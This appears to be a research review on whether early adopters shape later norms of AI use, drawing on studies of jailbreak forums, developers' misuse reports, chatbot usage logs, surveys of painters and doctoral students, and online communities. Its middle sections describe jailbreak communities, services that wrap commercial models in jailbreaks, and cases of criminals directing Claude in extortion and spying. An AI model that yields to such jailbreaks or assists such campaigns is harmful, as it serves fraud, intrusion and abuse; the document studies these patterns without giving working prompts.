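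They also address what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's caution is pointless when people can use another company's model. They reply that obstacles stop casual users even when determined ones get through, and that many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They mainly compare this to online piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who can't find a pirated film can buy a legal copy, while someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no legitimate substitute. It is also imperfect because one determined person can make thousands of images or share a tool with many others.

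Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely available models set expectations and norms for later ones. Their example is the image dataset behind Stable Diffusion. Developers kept using it until its creators released a cleaned version in August 2024, and it still influences the models they trained on it. This is good evidence that early files and tools last. It is weaker evidence about norms, because X users could ask Grok for similar images without sharing the attitudes of Stable Diffusion's first users.

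A stronger test of company choices would require an open-weight model that was as good as its rivals, had effective safeguards and reached the public before any unguarded alternative. Stable Diffusion 2.0 could not serve as this test because it was released three months after an unguarded alternative.

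## Jailbreak communities and the later misuse of chatbots

People who downloaded Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter, but people using a chatbot that runs on a company's servers need a jailbreak to get around its refusals. Users began posting jailbreaks online as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within a few months they had their own forums and a handful of well-known experts.

Members of jailbreak forums openly broke a developer's rules from the start, so the forums are an obvious place to look for signs of later misuse. However, many early jailbreakers broke the rules without intending harm, often just to get a rude joke, and the people who later used chatbots to run scams may never have visited a jailbreak forum.

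### Who took part, and for how long

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts (written inputs for chatbots) that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They searched Reddit, the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Going mostly by users' own labels, they counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. These jailbreaks came from at least 803 accounts.

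For most of these people, sharing jailbreaks was a passing interest. Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared only one. Just 28 stayed active for more than 100 days, with an average of nine jailbreaks each, so 3.5 percent of the accounts supplied up to 18 percent of the total. The busiest account posted 36 over 250 days, and three accounts supplied all 61 jailbreaks from one Discord server. (Some of the one-time contributors may have been regulars under other names.)

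Readers greatly outnumbered contributors. Reddit's main jailbreak forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members in 2023, but only 183 accounts posted the jailbreaks researchers collected there. The true number was probably higher, because the researchers looked for prompts in a standard format and would have missed others.

Shen and colleagues also describe 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts rather than groups of people. The researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the most similar pairs, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

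The earliest and most widely shared cluster first appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept blocking it. People kept sharing jailbreaks even as individual ones stopped spreading.

The places where people shared jailbreaks also changed. Until August 2023, at least 62 percent of each month's jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord, but from September more than 75 percent came from websites. Some users had begun to publish a jailbreak and a chatbot together as a ready-made service, and forums became more of a place to advertise these services. Much like customers of the apps that make sexual deepfakes, visitors to these sites could use a jailbreak without asking for help or learning what forum members approved of.

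These figures may overstate how complete the move was. One website, FlowGPT, accounts for 405 of the 509 jailbreaks from websites, and the researchers watched only six Discord servers, chosen from the 20 largest in their search results. Smaller servers could have been active without appearing in the data. Some Discord users asked one another not to post their jailbreaks publicly, for fear that developers would notice. One cluster that began on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit.

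### Curiosity, play and worry

The first jailbreakers had mixed motives, and few of those who spoke to researchers needed the answers they were trying to get. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active participants in online discussions and asking each one to suggest others. The group included professors, students, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men. The researchers had approached 12 people who weren't, and four agreed to talk. Fortune (2023) described a similar mix of tech workers, professors and anonymous Reddit users.

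Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed jailbroke chatbots in their own time, out of curiosity or for enjoyment. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another said they would try a single question and find an hour or two had gone by. Alex Albert, who founded the website Jailbreak Chat, told Fortune that getting past a refusal was like unlocking the next level of a video game.

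Many interviewees also worried that companies had less control over their models than they claimed, and wanted the public to see this. Some doubted that offensive text matters much when the only reader is the person who asked for it, and were more concerned about misinformation and automated hacking. Others had personal ambitions. One had written a post that about 100,000 people saw, another hoped to be offered a job doing this work, and a few already had such jobs.

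These early jailbreakers had unwritten norms. They published what they found, built on one another's work and were careful to give credit. One interviewee, who had collected many examples in a blog post, insisted that most of them came from other people. Publishing jailbreaks carried little stigma, and only one interviewee recalled any criticism for it.

But they hadn't agreed on what they were doing. When the researchers asked what the activity was called, six people said "prompt engineering" and four said "red teaming", a military and computer-security term for attacking one's own side to find its weaknesses. Others said "alchemy", "spellcasting" or "fairness evaluation". In Pinch and Bijker's terms, the activity was far from closure, since people could see the same behavior as a game, an art or a safety test.

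The interviews are good evidence of how the most visible jailbreakers saw themselves, but not of whether early jailbreakers in general were harmless. Inie and colleagues chose the name "red teaming" for the activity themselves and defined it partly by the absence of malice. They also acknowledge that people are unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. The Discord users who kept their jailbreaks from developers clearly didn't share the norm of publishing everything, and nobody has interviewed them about why.

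### Jailbreaking without a community

By the middle of 2024, far more people were jailbreaking chatbots than had ever posted about it on a forum. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28 percent of those who answered the question had deliberately tried to get something the chatbot had refused to give them. Weekly users made up 36 percent of the representative sample from which the researchers recruited, which implies that roughly one British adult in ten had tried this.

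This broad definition of jailbreaking covers anyone who pressed on after a refusal, including one person who thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. But it fits the question of where the habit comes from. Only 351 people said a chatbot had ever refused them, and 231 of these, about two-thirds, had tried to get around a refusal.

Grosse and Ebert found that both the newest and the longest-standing chatbot users jailbroke more than those in between. If jailbreaking had spread from the first users, the longest-standing users should have been the most likely to do it, with newer users catching up as they met them. Once the researchers accounted for age, education and other traits, length of use didn't predict jailbreaking. Nothing else in their model did either, so this is weak evidence against a founder effect. They also didn't ask whether people had copied a jailbreak from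 somewhere. Still, people don't need a community to teach them to rephrase a question, and refusals give them an obvious reason to try.

The motives partly matched those of the first jailbreakers. Entertainment and testing the chatbot's limits were common reasons, but about half of the people who had tried to get around a refusal said they did so partly because they wanted the information. Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried (32 percent compared with 16 percent), so the shortage of women among the early interviewees probably wasn't just an accident of recruitment.

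Forum posts are a poor way to measure a habit this common. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum and noted that people write about what seems worth posting. Posts about programming became rarer, perhaps because this use had become routine or because people had moved to specialized forums. A fall in posts about jailbreaks could likewise mean that people still used them but had lost interest in discussing them.

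Dedicated jailbreak forums don't seem to have made their members' methods much more elaborate. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even on these forums, and that toxic replies from chatbots became less common over time.

### Paid testing

Developers soon began to draw on the hobbyists' work. Inie and colleagues report that companies were short of people who could test their models, and that a few enthusiasts' public collections of jailbreaks became a resource for these companies. Albert stopped updating Jailbreak Chat in May 2023 and later joined Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots misbehave in a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In February 2025,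 Anthropic challenged the public to jailbreak a test version of Claude and paid four people a total of $55,000.

Contests have also brought in people who weren't early jailbreakers. Some of the people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), who study the testing of language models, said a competition had first interested them in the subject. It is unknown how many people have moved from hobby forums to paid work. The best-known cases are a poor guide because companies are most likely to hire people who are already well known.

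Computer hackers went through something similar a generation earlier. *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), by Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman, describes how hackers turned themselves from suspected criminals into security professionals, mostly during the 1990s. Software companies often ignored hackers who reported flaws, or treated them as vandals, so hackers published the flaws in full on mailing lists, which embarrassed the companies into fixing them. In 1998 members of the L0pht, a Boston hacker group, testified before the US Senate about weak computer security, and two years later the group became part of a security company. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, are now routine.

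Like the hackers of the 1990s, the first jailbreakers published everything, distrusted companies' assurances and hoped for a job. They had job offers within months, whereas the hackers had to fight for years to be accepted. Hackers had already established contests, bounties and the idea of a red team, which AI developers could borrow. A different set of first jailbreakers would probably have received much the same offers. If any early adopters had a lasting influence here, it was the hackers.

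Paid work may also weaken the norm of publishing everything. Bug bounties commonly require people to keep a flaw private until the company has fixed it. Inie and colleagues report that some of the first professional testers already had an invitation-only chat group in early 2023, although they kept borrowing ideas from public posts.

### Reddit's ban

On December 18, 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had over 229,000 members. In its notice, Reddit said only that the forum had violated Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal working of the site. According to the report, members had no warning. X's new terms, due to take effect on January 15, 2026, prohibited users from jailbreaking its AI systems.

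The forum had grown about 17-fold since Shen and colleagues studied it, so at most 6 percent of its members at the time of the ban could have belonged in 2023. Members kept sharing jailbreaks even though nearly all of them were new, so the practice passes the test of durability.

The ban provides much less evidence about the founders' influence than Reddit's 2018 ban on sexual deepfakes did, because it came three years after ChatGPT's release, when jailbreaks were available on many other sites. PiunikaWeb reports that former members were filling Discord servers, but gives no numbers. Even a large move to Discord wouldn't be surprising, because a third of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 came from there. As with MrDeepFakes, continued activity after the ban could mean either that the community survived or that most people never needed it.

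### What GPT-3's first users did

OpenAI had a chance to see how early users behaved before it released ChatGPT. In June 2020, it began to let outside developers use GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, starting with a private test. The company expected GPT-3 to attract people who wanted to produce misleading political content. It later expected Codex, a related model that wrote computer code, to attract people who wanted malicious software.

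OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes a much wider range of misuse. The company had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3, and some of the misuse was of kinds it hadn't anticipated or had expected to be rare. Its examples are spam advertising dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies with the model.

OpenAI had also misjudged what political misuse would look like. Because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. When it tested longer outputs with a few customers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts, which could make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

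Latitude's game AI Dungeon used GPT-3 to write interactive stories with its players. In April 2021, Latitude introduced a filter after OpenAI found that some players were producing sexual stories about children. Many other players protested because the filter also caught innocent text and Latitude's staff were reading private stories.

OpenAI admitted GPT-3's first customers from a waitlist and reviewed what they planned to build, so the record of early misuse leaves out anyone this process kept away. The screening was limited, however, because an approved customer such as AI Dungeon could bring in large numbers of users whom OpenAI hadn't approved.

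### Misuse in 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish reports on some of the offenders they catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network apparently in Cambodia, a covert propaganda campaign probably from Russia, and a group of Chinese-language accounts that wanted help with phishing. OpenAI also said that year that some ChatGPT users were still trying to produce sexual stories about children.

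The misuse cases Anthropic reported in 2025 depended more on what newer models can do. In August it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money from them. Another offender had used Claude to write ransomware for sale, and North Korean workers had used it to get and keep technical jobs under false identities. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had made Claude carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign against about 30 targets.

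The table compares these cases with the misuse among GPT-3's first users.

| Misuse | GPT-3's first users, 2020 to early 2022 | Developers' reports, 2025 | Did it need abilities GPT-3 lacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early and late** | | | |
| Deceptive advertising and scams | Spam for medical products | Yes | No |
| Sexual stories about children | AI Dungeon | Yes | No |
| **Early only** | | | |
| Racist role-play | Yes | Not featured | No |
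| **Late only** | | | |
| Political influence campaigns | Expected, but no example given | Yes | Only for video |
| Phishing | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
| Writing malicious software | Expected, but no example given | Yes | Partly |
| Doing a remote job under a false identity | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying out most of a break-in | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

Only two of the eight categories appear in both periods, and one of them matches only because its label is broad enough to cover both spam for medical products and an organized scam network. Both deceive people for money, but anyone in 2022 who predicted the scam network from the spam would have been guessing. If the table had separate rows for spam and organized fraud, the sexual stories would be the only match.

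GPT-3's first users couldn't have revealed the last two kinds of misuse, because the model couldn't operate other software over many steps or do a programmer's daily work. But it could write a phishing message or a short political post. If those were rare among its first users, it was probably because few offenders had access and OpenAI was less able to recognize them.

The misuse OpenAI originally feared matches the 2025 reports better than the misuse it first encountered. The reports prominently feature the influence campaigns and malicious software it had expected, but not racist role-play. This makes sense if misuse comes mainly from demand that existed before the technology. Propagandists and hackers were already active before GPT-3, so an expert could consider what they would want from it, while early users were a poor sample of those groups.

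But the match may be partly artificial. Companies hire investigators to look for propaganda and hacking, so their reports are bound to contain both. Racist role-play surely continued after 2022, but threat reports don't cover users who do it alone. A company may also prefer to publish cases that make its investigators look good, or withhold cases that would embarrass it or help other offenders.

The examples also don't show how common each type of misuse is. OpenAI's account from 2022 doesn't divide its "hundreds of actors" by type, and a dozen case studies from 2025 can't show what share of misuse each type represents. Individual companies also see only part of what an offender does. OpenAI found that many of the people it banned seemed to use several companies' models. The propagandists, for example, had ChatGPT write prompts that were apparently meant for other video generators. Someone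 who runs an open-weight model on a private computer won't appear in any company's records.

A fairer comparison would take random samples of conversations from each period and have people who didn't know the dates sort them into the same categories. Developers have the records for this, at least for the years they have kept.

### Whether serious offenders came from the forums

Most of the offenders in OpenAI's 2025 report don't look like former hobbyists. The company repeatedly found them adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. The scam network, for instance, wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Much of that work, such as correcting a message's grammar, looks innocent and requires no jailbreak. The network's members had learned to run scams elsewhere and would have taken up any tool that helped.

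Offenders have used the hobbyists' work, though. In January 2025 Google reported that some people misusing its chatbot, Gemini, had pasted in publicly available jailbreaks, but that the attempts failed. Offenders could copy these jailbreaks without joining a forum or sharing its members' motives.

Criminals have also charged for the kind of unrestricted chatbot use that hobbyists' jailbreaks offered for free. A service called WormGPT, advertised as a chatbot without restrictions, appeared on a hacking forum in mid-2023, and many imitations followed. In *Malla*, Zilong Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 212 malicious services built on language models. Some used models that had no safeguards, while others passed customers' requests to ordinary commercial models along with a jailbreak. Because sellers could use models without safeguards, these services would probably exist even if nobody had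 ever shared a jailbreak for fun, though perhaps with worse models.

A court case comes closer to connecting a jailbreaking community with serious offenses. In early 2025, Microsoft accused members of an international group of using stolen customer credentials to reach its AI services, getting around the safeguards and reselling access. People then used the services to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft said some members built the tools, others distributed them and the rest made images, much as in the deepfake forums. One case can't show how often hobbyists go on to do such things, or whether these people would have found another way to make the images.

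Tracing individuals from the early forums to later crimes would be difficult, because most used pseudonyms and most posted only once. Proof that an offender had once jailbroken a chatbot for fun would mean little without a comparison group, since by 2024 about a quarter of regular users in Britain had tried to get around a refusal.

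## How everyday use of chatbots changed as more people joined

Most of what people type into a chatbot breaks no rules and never appears on a forum. Several developers have published analyses of their logs of these ordinary conversations, and some of the analyses compare people who joined at different times.

### ChatGPT's first users changed too

According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. The share with typically masculine names fell from about 80 percent in ChatGPT's first months to 48 percent in July 2025. This mix can change only when people join or leave, but what people do with ChatGPT can also change when existing users pick up new habits.

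Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify a sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent of the total in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. The number of work messages grew 3.4-fold over that year, while the number of non-work messages grew eightfold. These totals don't show whether existing users changed their habits or newcomers used ChatGPT differently. If existing users had carried on exactly as before, newcomers could have produced the same totals by sending 77 percent of their messages for purposes other than work.

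More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within cohorts, so the earlier users had themselves moved toward personal use. Later cohorts sent a larger share of non-work messages, according to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), but the differences were fairly small, and most messages in every cohort were non-work. The earliest cohorts still used ChatGPT the most.

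The first users moved toward a pattern that was slightly more common among newcomers, whereas a founder effect predicts that newcomers will move toward the first users' habits. Something that affected both groups seems a more likely cause, such as better models or new features that everyone received at once. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives a later example. After the company released a new image generator in April 2026, which new and longtime users could start using that month, making and analyzing pictures and other media grew to 7.8 percent of messages.

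The changing mix of users poorly explains some of the other trends. Chatterji and colleagues found that people with typically feminine names were more likely to use ChatGPT for writing. The growth in their share of users should, by itself, have raised writing's share of messages, but that share fell from about a third to about a quarter in a year.

But a cohort's mix of messages can change even if none of its members change what they use AI for. Suppose a cohort consists of one person who sends ten work messages a day and another who sends ten personal ones. If the first person moves five of those daily messages to a workplace account, which the study didn't cover, the cohort's measured personal share rises from 50 to 67 percent.

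Programming probably followed a similar pattern. Technical help fell from 18 percent of work-related messages in July 2024 to just over 10 percent a year later. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that technical work is moving to Codex, the company's separate coding tool. The newest figures, in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026 but still exclude Codex and workplace accounts. An early use can therefore seem to decline when its users have only moved to a more suitable product.

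### Copilot users who kept their habits

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether individuals change how they use chatbots. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, between April and September 2024. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day to see how overall use was changing.

Over those six months, looking up simple facts fell from 62 to 49 percent of conversations, while writing or producing text rose from 6 to 12 percent. Individual users also changed, writing sentences that were 6 to 10 percent longer, for example, but changes across the whole population were typically about three times as large. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that the overall trends came mainly from new users with different habits.

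They checked this by looking at people who used Copilot on only one to four days. Those who arrived later in the six months differed from earlier arrivals in the same direction as the overall trend. That fits their conclusion, but these people joined and used the product at almost the same date, so a change in the product that affected only first-time visitors would produce the same pattern.

These results may be compatible with the ChatGPT study, although they seem to contradict it. A few people who sent many more messages than others could shift Chatterji and colleagues' figures, but they would have little effect on Hicke and Tomlinson's averages, which gave each user within a group equal weight. The products also differed, since many people came to Copilot from a search engine, and the studies measured different things over different periods. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing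 how many individuals in its cohorts changed their own mix of work and personal use.

Neither study gives much support to a founder effect. ChatGPT's early users didn't keep their original mix of uses, and Copilot's newcomers arrived with different habits and mostly kept them. One would expect this because chatbot use is private. People don't see one another's conversations, so c in the copying model should be close to zero unless they learn from friends, colleagues or guides.

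However, Hicke and Tomlinson's "earlier" group probably leaves out most of Copilot's first and keenest users. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, but the logs didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers identified new users by removing everybody who had been active in the first three months of 2024.

### New tasks, old phrasing

People may keep phrasing their requests the same way even as they ask for new things. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. They separated the task in each opening request from the wording around it, such as "can you" or "I need".

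Regular users kept trying new kinds of tasks at a steady rate, but the number of different phrasings they used soon leveled off. Fitted curves imply that after 20 conversations, an average user had tried about 14 kinds of tasks but only three or four kinds of phrasing. People who said "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else.

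A polite person would say "please" in early and late conversations even if the first few had no influence. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate such habits from the effect of early conversations by using a statistical model that allowed for stable differences between users. Early wording still predicted later wording, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish cause. Hicke and Tomlinson show that WildChat also attracted unusually heavy and skilled users, so casual users may behave differently.

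The first few conversations may set a person's habits, but those habits didn't spread to other users. Different users' phrasing became no more alike over time, so newcomers had no shared convention to inherit. Individual habits weren't permanent either, since people began experimenting again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT users had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first 28 days. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people did 10 to 30 percent fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. Both findings can be true because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a number that can't fall. For example, someone who does five kinds in the first month and then four a month, one of them new each time, will have tried ten by the end of the sixth month, even though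 they now do 20 percent fewer kinds a month than at the start.

### Experienced Claude users

Use of Claude has broadened too. Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of its Economic Index that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, its chat website, fell from 24 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 19 percent in February 2026. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent over the same period. Anthropic compares this to the usual course of adoption, in which the first users concentrate on a few valuable tasks such as coding and later users bring a much wider range of tasks.

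The fall in concentration took place over only three months, though, and it followed a slight rise in the top ten tasks' share in Anthropic's previous edition, so it wasn't part of a long trend. Part of the fall came from coding work moving to Claude Code, which Anthropic counts separately. Coursework also dropped from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on vacation. That drop alone would have raised personal use from 35 to 38 percent. Anthropic attributes some of the remaining rise to a wave of more casual users who signed up around February.

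Anthropic also compared people who had joined at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-term users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and about 5 points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, the gap in success fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for country, the version of Claude and the purpose of the conversation.

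One possible explanation is that people learn over time how to phrase a request, what background to supply and which tasks to avoid. Anthropic considers its results consistent with this. Adjusting for the task rules out the simplest alternative, that experienced users bring easier work.

The first users may also have been better at using chatbots from the start. Given the same coding task, a professional programmer is more likely than a beginner to describe the problem well to Claude and notice a mistake. If programmers signed up earlier, experience with Claude will seem to improve results even if nobody learns from using it.

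Another possible explanation is that disappointed users left. Suppose 100 people join at once. Half succeed in 80 percent of their conversations and half in 60 percent, for an average of 70 percent. If 30 of the less successful users quit within six months, the average for the remaining 70 is about 74 percent. That increase of about 4 points is the same size as Anthropic's adjusted gap, even though no one has improved.

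The Copilot study, which followed the same people over time, points more to selection than to learning. Those who went on to use Copilot often were already completing more of their tasks early on, and their completion rate then rose by only 0 to 2 percent. But the measure of completion was unreliable. Two people who checked a sample of the software's judgments agreed with each other only 62 percent of the time. Claude's users in 2026 were also doing much longer and more complicated jobs than most Copilot users in 2024, so they may have had more to learn. Anthropic could test whether learning or selection explains the advantage by tracking people from the day they join and counting those who quit. Latecomers can catch up with practice if the advantage comes from learning, but many won't if it comes from selection.

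Early and new users still differed in June. In that month's edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) describes early adopters as "highly technical" and says the newest users bring tasks from lower-paid occupations. Women made up only 12 percent of the roughly 9,700 survey respondents whose answers Anthropic could link to their use of Claude. The survey left out infrequent users, so the share among all users may be higher. Still, 12 percent is far below the share at ChatGPT, where most users have typically feminine names. The early gender imbalance has apparently lasted among Claude's users after disappearing among ChatGPT's, perhaps because Claude still attracts so many programmers.

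### What the logs leave out

Comparing cohorts in any of these logs would not reveal a founder effect that worked through the product, because all cohorts would change together. For instance, if ChatGPT's first users gave long, confident replies the best ratings and OpenAI trained the model to suit them, everyone who came later would get such replies too.

Logs also leave out the use of models that people run on their own computers. These users are probably more technical than average, and many may have been among the first to try chatbots. If they left ChatGPT for local models, ChatGPT's early cohorts would look less technical in the logs than they were.

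Logs can't show why someone used a chatbot. An email drafted with ChatGPT looks the same whether its author was curious, in a hurry or told to use it by a manager. Logs also don't show whether the author would admit to using ChatGPT or think less of a colleague for using it. Developers' reports on misuse describe what the company forbids rather than what users disapprove of. To learn about norms, researchers have to ask people or watch them enforce a rule.

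### Painters who changed their minds

For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed a group of Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. The group began with 17 painters, only one of whom had used generative AI in creative work. The table shows how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Statement | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
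|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a positive attitude toward applying AI to creative work | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works are important issues that need clarification | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

The painters' early hostility reversed within two years, with hardly any turnover. Four people had dropped out by 2024, but even if all four had answered zero that year, the average for the first statement would have been above 6. (The paper's records may contain mistakes. It quotes one painter in 2025 whom it lists as having left after 2022, and the 14 people it says took part in 2023 can't have produced all of that year's averages.)

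People who held out against AI felt pressure to use it as others did. In 2022, one painter said that colleagues kept posting AI drafts in their group chat and that ignoring them meant feeling out of touch. Another said in 2023 that people had laughed at AI drawings a year earlier, but now "nobody finds it strange anymore". By 2024, some clients were asking why a painter hadn't used AI. In Bicchieri's terms, the painters first learned that others were using AI, then that others no longer disapproved of it.

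The painters' accounts are better evidence of early adopters influencing others than anything in the chatbot logs, because the painters could see their colleagues' work and described reacting to it. But they also said that the pictures had become much better and that AI saved them a lot of time. Their colleagues and clients had the same reasons to change, so AI might have become normal at about the same pace regardless of who tried it first. Professionals ended up more favorable than hobbyists (close to 8 compared with about 6), which suggests that commercial pressure mattered, but the comparison covers only five professionals and three hobbyists.

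Concern about copyright didn't fade as use spread. The survey asked only whether the issue needed clarifying, so a painter who used AI every day could still agree. Some painters who accepted AI as a tool also limited which parts of a picture they used it for. One made certain parts of each picture, such as a character's face, entirely without AI.

### Where doctoral students draw the line

Researchers also distinguish between tasks. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analyzed a survey by the journal *Nature* of 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine, from 107 countries. It asked in mid-2025 how comfortable they were with using AI for five research activities. A statistical method that groups people with similar answers found four types:

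| Type | Share | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labor | 44% | Comfortable with AI for finding and summarizing papers, much less so for writing, analyzing data or designing experiments |
| Status quo | 34% | Uncomfortable with AI for all five activities |
| All-purpose | 16% | Comfortable with AI for all five activities |
| Undecided | 7% | Mostly "don't know" |

Angelini and Lyrvall suggest that the largest group's boundary roughly follows older ideas about what a scientist has to do to deserve credit for a discovery. They can't confirm this, because the survey measured comfort and not whether people thought a use was legitimate. Someone might be uncomfortable letting AI analyze data only because it makes mistakes. The respondents also chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for doctoral students in general.

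Angelini and Lyrvall found no clear difference between students in the first two years of a doctorate and those who started before chatbots were common, so starting when chatbots were already available doesn't seem to have made students more accepting of AI. If AI's first academic users had set the norm and passed it on, the two groups might have differed. But both could have learned the same standards from supervisors, or reached the same view of what AI does well.

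Some respondents also used AI without approving of it. About 84 percent used it in their research at least occasionally, yet 34 percent were of the type that was uncomfortable with all five activities. Even if every non-user was of that type, at least 18 percent of all respondents were uncomfortable but used AI anyway, and a chatbot's logs would not show their discomfort.

### A ban by an older community

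AI's first users don't necessarily set the rules for it, because AI also enters communities that already have rules and moderators. In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for software whose code anyone can use and modify, banned any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) describes the new rules and the reaction to them.

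The ban's conditions also exclude some software made without AI. A project must be at least a year old, with an existing community and about three or more contributors. One user had maintained a package for nine years without AI but no longer qualified, because nobody else had worked on it. The moderators couldn't tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones, so they also told people who don't speak English to find another community.

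These conditions favor people and projects with a history, much as Usenet's regulars favored people with university addresses. They also suggest that the moderators were worried about more than the ethics of AI. When a forum receives too many new projects to check, moderators can save work by requiring signs of effort that are hard to fake, and AI has made the software itself a much weaker sign of effort.

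It isn't clear that members share the norm behind the ban. Another moderator publicly disagreed with the language requirement and had learned of the changes only from moderation notices. More than a dozen commenters asked whether the ban now covered Linux, perhaps the best-known open-source project, arguing that its creator uses AI in his work on it. The moderator who announced the rules said there was no "objective" way to apply them, so individual moderators will decide in practice what they forbid. Members who try to post a project and then write to ask for an exception are permanently banned, so the people most affected have little chance to change the rule from inside the community.

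## Attempts to choose or shape the first users

The moderators of r/opensource could set rules for AI because their community already existed. A company with a new product usually has no community yet, but it can influence the one that forms in three ways: choosing its first users, showing newcomers rules and good examples, or designing the product so that users see what others do with it.

Choosing the first users affects later ones only if newcomers copy the people already there. A posted rule or a public gallery can influence each newcomer directly, even after all the founders have left. So the success of a posted rule is not evidence that hand-picking the first users works.

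### Recruiting for The WELL

The WELL, a text-only discussion service that opened near San Francisco in 1985, picked many of its first members. Larry Brilliant, who sold conferencing software, wanted a ready-made group to test it on, so he approached Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas that had been popular with people leaving the cities for communes. *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy* (Turner, 2005) reports that the several hundred people who joined in the first years included the catalog's readers and staff, programmers from a conference that Brand and his colleagues had held a year earlier, and journalists from publications such as *Time* and the *New York Times*. The journalists got free accounts. Other members paid an $8 subscription and $2 an hour, while competing services charged $25 an hour.

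Kevin Kelly, who edited one of Brand's magazines, later listed the founders' goals. One was that "the early users were to design the system for later users", which is a plain statement of seeding.

The managers had little interest in policing members. Three of the first managers had lived on a Tennessee commune called The Farm, and they stayed out of arguments whenever they could. In six years, the managers expelled three people and let all three return. They relied instead on software that let members hide posts by anyone they disliked and erase their own old posts. The log-in screen also displayed a reminder that members were responsible for their own words.

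The WELL grew from about 600 users in the summer of 1985 to about 6,600 in 1992, by the estimates Turner cites, so the first 600 could have made up at most 9 percent of the later membership. But share of membership is a poor measure of influence, since 70 people wrote half of all the contributions in 1992.

The WELL's influence beyond its members is easier to see. Turner says contacts made there helped produce *Wired*, the online magazine *Salon* and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. One member, Howard Rheingold, popularized the phrase "virtual community" with a 1993 book about the service, and many researchers adopted the book's assumptions. Turner thinks the free accounts for journalists greatly increased the WELL's influence on public views of computer networks. If he is right, the managers' most effective choice was to admit people who would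 write about the WELL.

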